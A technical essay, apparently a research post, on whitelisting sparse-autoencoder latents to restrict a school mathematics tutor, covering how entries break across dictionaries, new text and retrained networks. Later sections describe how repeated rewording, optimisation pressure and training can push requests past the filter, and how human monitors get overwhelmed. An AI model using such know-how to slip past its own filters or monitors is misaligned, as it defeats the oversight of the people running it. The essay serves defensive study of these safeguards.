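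In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) give every broad latent its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 narrower latents. They assume that a network represents a corgi as the direction for dogs plus a second part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and that these second parts lie in a low-dimensional space. The small dictionary runs only when its broad latent is active, and only one of its latents can be active at a time. On Gemma-2-2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard autoencoder.

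Allowing only one narrow latent at a time works for breeds of dog but not for branches of mathematics, because a passage on coordinate geometry is both algebra and geometry, and the small dictionary can activate only one of the two at each token. The narrow latents also aren't always kinds of the broad one. Muchane and colleagues found latents for engagement and divorce under one for marriage, which belong to the same subject, though a divorce isn't a kind of marriage. A latent for Newton's life could similarly sit under one for mathematics, and a whitelist entry for the broad latent would then admit the biography.

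The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns each latent below the top level to one parent, and the latent can fire only when that parent does. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the upper levels have to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, the Tree SAE did about as well as Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption and splitting, though it had more dead latents than other designs. During training, dead latents are reassigned to the parents with the most reconstruction error per child. A mathematics latent could therefore end up with many narrow children because mathematical text is hard to reconstruct, regardless of how many branches the subject has.

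Both designs guarantee that a narrow latent fires only when its parent does, so a whitelist entry for algebra permits only inputs that also activate the parent latent for mathematics. But adding narrow latents to the whitelist no longer fixes false refusals, because when the mathematics latent is off, every latent beneath it is off too.

### Which level the entry names

Suppose one of these designs works as intended, and the dictionary has a latent that fires on all mathematics, one for algebra and one for quadratic equations. The whitelist's designer still has to choose which of the three levels matches what the school intends.

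A Matryoshka dictionary makes this choice easier than a set of separate dictionaries would. The encoder computes each latent's value once, regardless of prefix, so whitelisting the mathematics latent permits the same passages whether the designer considers the first 2,048 latents or all 65,536. With separate dictionaries of those sizes, the designer would have to compare two different mathematics latents.

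The levels a dictionary has still depend on the prefix sizes chosen before training. With a first prefix of 128 latents, as in the *Feature Hedging* experiments, the prefix may have room for a technical writing latent but not a mathematics latent. The mathematics latent might then fall in the second group, and narrower latents could still absorb part of it unless they fall in a later group. With a first prefix of 6,144 latents, mathematics and algebra might both fit in the prefix, and the algebra latent could absorb part of the mathematics latent.

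Bussmann and colleagues tried three, five and ten prefixes and concluded that the exact number was not critical, although three gave more absorption and ten gave worse reconstruction. They also tried drawing new prefix sizes at random for each training batch, with similar or slightly worse results. With random sizes, some prefix will end between almost any two latents during training, so the latents are ordered from broad to narrow without fixed levels. But these comparisons used scores averaged over many latents, which would hardly have moved if a mathematics latent had started covering physics as the prefixes changed.

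### Evidence that a level is real

To test whether the prefix sizes set the mathematics latent's boundary, the designer could train several dictionaries with different first prefixes, such as 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 latents, and run the broad latents on the same passages. If the boundary moves steadily as the prefix grows, it depends on the prefix size. If it stays in place across this fourfold range, and also when the sizes are random, something other than the prefixes must set it.

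A broad latent could still reflect a correlation in the text. Hedging can merge two features that often occur together into one broad latent, even if the network has no parent feature for them. A useful control would be to run the same training on an artificial dataset with correlated features but no hierarchy. If this still produces a convincing parent latent, a broad latent in a language model is weak evidence of a broad concept.

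Cao and colleagues also compare directions in their test. They train a linear probe to recognise when the narrow latent fires, then check whether the narrow latent and its supposed parent are both among the five latents in the dictionary whose directions are closest to the probe's. An algebra latent and a mathematics latent would pass if both help to reconstruct the network's representation of algebra passages. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in other designs, but the Tree SAE training objective pushes parents and children towards passing. A pass would be stronger evidence of a parent-child relationship in a dictionary trained without such an objective.

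A stronger test would change a feature inside the network and measure the effect on the network's behaviour. Shi and colleagues reserve their strongest claims about features for this kind of evidence. For the tutor, researchers could remove the mathematics direction from passages on algebra, geometry and probability, and check whether the network loses the same ability in each, such as continuing a calculation, while still handling accounts as well as before. If the effect carried over to branches that weren't used to choose the latent, the network would be using something general at that level. If each branch needed its own direction removed, the broad latent would be a summary that the prefix had imposed on the dictionary.

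## What happens to an entry when the dictionary, the data or the model changes

Suppose the designer finds a mathematics latent that passes these tests, and a school starts using the tutor. The designer ran the tests on one dictionary, one collection of passages and one network. A school that keeps the tutor for several years will probably change all three.

### Moving an entry to a larger dictionary

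If only the dictionary changes, the designer doesn't have to translate the entry, because the old encoder still works on the same activations. A latent with a threshold is a linear classifier, so keeping its encoder weights and offset preserves the entry exactly. With a TopK autoencoder, the designer has to keep the whole encoder, because the other latents determine whether this one is among the k largest. The designer does have to translate entries when they want something the old dictionary lacked, such as a latent for knot theory, or when other tools require the new dictionary and the school doesn't have the resources to run both.

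A translation has four steps:

1. For each latent on the old list, find the latents in the new dictionary that cover the same cases.
2. Put all of these successors on the new list.
3. Decide what to do with merged latents, which also succeed latents that were not on the old list.
4. Decide what to do with novel latents, which succeed nothing.

The designer can match latents by direction or by activation. Leask and colleagues link two latents when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions exceeds a threshold. This doesn't require running text through the model, but it misses latents that have absorbed a small part of the mathematics direction. Matching by activation links latents that fire on the same tokens. It can find the latents that the first method misses, but only if they fire on the text the designer runs. One-to-one matching, which the research group EleutherAI used to compare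 training runs, is unsuitable with either method. For the San Francisco latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, it would keep one successor and drop the other ten.

Merged latents cause the most trouble. Leask and colleagues group all the latents that their links connect, then replace the smaller dictionary's latents in the group with the larger one's. On average, these swaps improved reconstruction and left fewer latents active. Swapping a whole group works for reconstruction, which uses every latent in the group, but a whitelist may name only some of them. If a new latent links an old mathematics latent to an old business-writing latent, both old latents are in the group, even though the old entry permitted only one.

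In that case there may be no exact translation. A new list permits every passage on which at least one of its latents fires, so an exact translation exists only if some choice of new latents permits exactly the same passages as the old entry.

| Passage | Old entry | New latent that fires |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Permits | A |
| Sum that ends in a total | Permits | B |
| Invoice that ends in a total | Refuses | B |
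| Business letter | Refuses | C |

A whitelist with only latent A blocks the sum, and one with both A and B allows the invoice. Raising B's threshold helps only if B activates more strongly on every sum than on every invoice. If the old latents had only split, each new latent would fire entirely inside or entirely outside the old entry's boundary, and the ones inside would together match the old entry exactly, as long as they left no gaps. A single new latent that fires on both sides of the boundary prevents an exact match.

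The designer then has to choose which errors to accept. If B fires on 60 passages that the old entry permitted and no other successor covers, and on 40 that it refused, listing B causes 40 false permissions and omitting it causes 60 false refusals. Listing B is better if a false permission is less than one and a half times as bad as a false refusal. This calculation treats the old entry's decisions as correct, so even a translation that matched them exactly would repeat the old entry's mistakes. A designer who still has the school's labelled passages should use those labels instead, and treat the successors as candidates for the whitelist.

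The natural default for a whitelist is to leave novel latents off until somebody has examined them. This can still change what an entry permits. If a new latent for knot theory has absorbed part of the mathematics direction, passages on knots that the old entry permitted will now be refused. A policy of admitting novel latents by default would have to be limited to those whose directions are close to a listed latent's, since most have nothing to do with mathematics. Even then, it might admit a latent for the lives of mathematicians.

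Suppose ten novel latents are close to the mathematics latents, and each fires on ten passages that nothing else on the list permits. Eight of them respond to mathematics and two to biographies. Leaving out all ten causes 80 false refusals, while admitting them causes 20 false permissions, so admitting them is better if a false permission is less than four times as bad as a false refusal. But pupils report refusals, whereas a biography that gets through may go unnoticed, so it is safer to refuse first and then look up which novel latents fire on the mathematical passages that the entry rejects.

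### A frozen dictionary on unfamiliar text

An entry can also change when the input text changes, even if the designer changes nothing. A pair of latents breaks the optimality condition if one fires only when the other does. In the GPT-2 Small dictionary that Dorrell tested, no pair did this on web text, even when the test covered 77 million pairs instead of 14 million, but some pairs did on French, German and computer code.

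In one of these pairs, the first latent fires on stray spaces in web text and the second on islands and beaches, as in "Sapelo Island". The two never fired together in that text. In Python code, the first fires on indentation and the second fires inside nested indentation, only where the first is also active. The encoder's weights are the same in both cases, so activations for nested code evidently have a component along the second latent's encoder weights, as activations for islands and beaches do in web text.

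If a geography tutor's entry for coasts listed that latent, the entry would start permitting nested code. Nobody could have predicted this from the latent's description or from a test on web passages. A latent can also start firing on almost everything. The latent for French loan words fires very widely on French Wikipedia. An entry that lists such a latent no longer excludes much French text, and an exception that relies on it blocks much of the French text that the rest of the entry would permit.

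The mathematics tutor could face the same problem if the school adds a programming course. On the thousand labelled passages, the list of eight latents permitted 180, of which 176 were mathematics. Suppose pupils then submit 500 passages of code that the school doesn't count as mathematics, and the indentation in 60 of them activates a listed latent. Precision falls from 98 to 73 per cent. Recall stays at 88 per cent, so a designer who rechecks only the mathematical passages will miss the fall in precision.

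Dorrell suggests using the optimality conditions as a quick test of whether a dictionary still fits its data. The test needs no labels, so the designer could run it whenever the tutor starts receiving a new kind of text. But it is easy to pass. A pair of latents can satisfy the condition if the narrower one fires on a single token while the broader one is off. When Dorrell applied the dictionary to the layer before the one it was trained on, the share of variance it failed to explain rose from 0.14 to 0.30, yet no pair broke the condition. A stricter test on groups of latents, which left out pairs that had already failed, found further failures only in code. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an entry still works, though a failure is a good reason to label new passages. The designer should also record how often each listed latent fires, which would make it easy to notice if an islands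 latent became active on a programming course.

### The same dictionary on a retrained network

Schools and developers also retrain the network itself. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on different tasks. Chopra then ran each copy's activations through a frozen dictionary of about 262,000 latents made for the original model. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and each fine-tuned copy after 2,000 training examples.

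| Fine-tuning task | Layer | Activations | Latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Activations that look almost unchanged can thus give quite different latent values. This may be because the autoencoder subtracts a constant vector before it computes the latents. Suppose the activation is (3, 1, 0) before fine-tuning and (3, 0.6, 0.8) afterwards, and the constant is (3, 0, 0). The cosine similarity between the two activations is 0.96 before the subtraction but only 0.6 after it.

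These similarities don't show how many latents crossed a threshold, because large changes in a few strong latents could produce the same figures. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of the latents. The researchers linked this subset to particular abilities by setting the most shifted latents to zero and measuring the model's accuracy on mathematics problems. Most whitelist entries might therefore survive fine-tuning, but the mathematics tutor's entry is a likely exception, since a school would fine-tune its tutor on mathematics.

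Earlier work was more encouraging about whole dictionaries. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that dictionaries trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked about as well on the chat versions as dictionaries trained on the chat versions themselves. The measure was how well the network still predicted text from the reconstructed activations. Transfer failed for the first Gemma 2B model, and for unusually large activations, which were fewer than 1 per cent of the total. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found that the result depends on the model and how it was fine-tuned, and that some latents may carry over even when the dictionary as a whole does badly.

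Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an entry still works. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested published dictionaries on models after pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero so that a network needs less computation. When a method called Wanda removed half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, unexplained variance rose only from 1.1 to 2.4 per cent, and L0, the number of latents active on a typical token, hardly changed. When the researchers instead removed the smallest weights, the dictionary still explained 92 per cent of the variance, but L0 fell from 11.4 to 4.5. With so many fewer latents active, an entry on that network could refuse many passages it used to permit.

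### Carrying an entry to another network

Once the dictionary no longer fits, the designer can train a crosscoder, which learns one set of latents for two networks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The encoder takes activations from both models and computes a single value for each latent. The decoder has two directions for latent j, one for each model, and their lengths show how much each model uses the latent:

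Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖))

A value of 0 means only the base model uses the latent, 1 means only the chat model does, and about ½ means both do. A mathematics latent near ½ appears to have survived retraining.

The original crosscoder design used an L1 penalty, which can shrink a latent's base direction to zero even though the base model still represents the concept weakly. The crosscoder can also label a latent as new when the base model represents the same concept through a different combination of latents. Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 latents that the L1 crosscoder classified as chat-only were not specific to the chat model. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both errors.

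Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even the better crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in retraining from an old one that now fires on different inputs. This distinction matters for a whitelist because the old entry's tests still apply only if the latent fires on the same passages. The crosscoder's latents also depend on both models' activations, so an entry that used them directly would require running both networks. Its reconstructions miss much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's closed 59 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, while replacing only the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

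Crosscoders can also compare networks of different designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some latents for each model and gives them no role in reconstructing the other. This guarantees that those latents are exclusive to one model, but whoever trains the crosscoder decides how many there can be. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary network with one that sends each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance, but whether its latents are meaningful still needs to be checked.

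A more direct method is to map one network's activations onto the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps (a matrix and an offset) to carry dictionary weights between language models of different sizes. For an entry, suppose the map recovers the old network's activation x from the new network's activation y, so that x ≈ Ay + c. The old rule w · x + b > t then becomes

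(Aᵀw) · y + (w · c + b) > t

The designer can apply this rule to the new network without training another dictionary. If the map's estimate of x is off by e, the left-hand side is off by w · e, which can reverse the result for passages close to the threshold. The error is likely to be largest on text unlike the text used to fit the map.

### Ontological crises

Translating an entry is a small version of an older problem, in which an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world and the agent later adopts a model without those things. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic objects, it has no obvious way to evaluate its goal.

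De Blanc's proposal also maps states in the new model back to states in the old one. It assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's value is the average of the old states' values over that distribution. De Blanc chooses this map together with one in the opposite direction, so that each model can be used to predict the other's transitions and observations as accurately as possible. This matches states by what follows from them. The equivalent for latents would be to compare their effects on the network's output as well as their directions.

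In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers there are five positions. The computed map sends each end to the corresponding end, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. The new middle position maps to the two old inner positions with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, it would have valued the middle position about half as much as its goal.

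A whitelist must either permit a case or not, so a partial match needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of one half, the middle position would count as the old second position, not the third, because of a difference of 0.007. Since the corridor is symmetrical, that difference probably came from the numerical search, which started from random values and kept the best of ten runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models, so nobody could simply apply it to a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents.

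Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses an AI that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers define carbon as a basic kind of atom, and the AI then learns that atoms have nuclei. The commonsense fix is to redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons, but according to the article, there is no known general formula for such a step. The new definition also raises the question of whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts. The tutor's designer faces a similar question if the new dictionary separates programs that calculate from prose that explains. Somebody then has to decide whether the program that lists prime numbers counts, which may not have needed a separate decision under the old entry.

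Refusing to update the model doesn't solve the problem. In Arbital's example, an AI that can only consider worlds made of classical atoms explains quantum experiments by supposing that a huge computer made of atoms is simulating them. Similarly, a frozen dictionary can only describe Python's nested indentation with latents it learned from web text.

An AI could ask its programmers how to reinterpret its goal, but Arbital points out that it may have defined "programmers" in the old terms too. The tutor avoids this regress because the school is outside the system and labels passages rather than latents. The same labelled passages can test an entry after any change of dictionary or network, but the school has to label new passages when the inputs change.

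### Why search makes rare errors matter

So far, precision has been measured on passages that were not written with the entry in mind. The list of eight admitted 4 of 800 unsuitable passages, or 0.5 per cent. If a pupil keeps rewording a forbidden request, and each attempt independently has that chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 39 per cent after 100 attempts and 92 per cent after 500. Real attempts are not independent, which can help the pupil, because one who finds that adding an equation gets a request accepted can do the same every time.

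A system that searches for the best permitted option can choose false permissions far more often than random selection would. Suppose it has 10,000 permitted plans, and 100 of them are false permissions because they fall outside the category the designer intended. The system scores plans by its own goal. Both groups have an average score of zero, but the standard deviation is 1 inside the category and 3 outside it, where plans can be more extreme. If scores are normally distributed, the best plan inside the category will score about 3.8 and the best outside it about 7.5. A random choice would be a false permission 1 per cent of the time, but the system's choice would almost always be one.

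The conclusion depends on the difference in spread. If both groups had the same distribution of scores, the best plan would be outside the category only 1 per cent of the time. Search favours mismatches when they score higher than proper cases, which is likely when the category exists to exclude options that would otherwise score well. Arbital gives the example of an AI that learns to produce smiling faces. Far more tiny molecular smiley faces than human ones could fit into the same amount of matter, so an AI that maximizes the number of faces will choose the tiny ones if its concept permits them.

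A tutor that only answers questions may not search in this way, but training it might have a similar effect. If developers reward the tutor for every helpful answer and the entry blocks some of them, training can favour whatever wording or internal activity gets an answer permitted. Each change to the dictionary, data or model also creates mismatches that nobody has tested, so an entry that has withstood a year of attempts to get around it can suddenly have a new weakness.

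### Whether people can check the unusual cases

The system can flag unusual cases for a person to check, as Arbital suggests for plans with steps unlike those that people have already approved. This works well for a planned change, because the designer can run the old and new entries side by side for a while and have a teacher read only the passages on which they disagree. If they disagree on 1 per cent of 10,000 passages, the teacher reads 100, and each verdict becomes another label. However, the teacher won't see the errors that both entries make.

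Unfamiliar text is harder to check because the system needs some measure of what is unusual. If that measure uses only the listed latents, nested code can look like an ordinary passage about islands. Too many false alarms are also a problem, because a teacher who receives 500 flagged passages a day, of which five are unsuitable, may soon approve them all without reading them properly.

Search can also find cases that the entry permits and that look acceptable to the person. The tutor is relatively safe from this because a teacher can read the whole passage, but inspecting a burrito will not reveal every poison. Arbital also discusses flagging any option that is the only permitted one with some special property the search was looking for. But this rule could flag everything, because every option a system plans is special at least in having been planned by that system.

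The tutor's designer could watch for pupils who reword a refused request until it gets through. A teacher should probably read any request that gets through after several refused versions, whichever latents it activates. This rule doesn't depend on the dictionary, so it still works when the dictionary, the data or the model changes, but it will miss a pupil who learned the successful wording from a friend.
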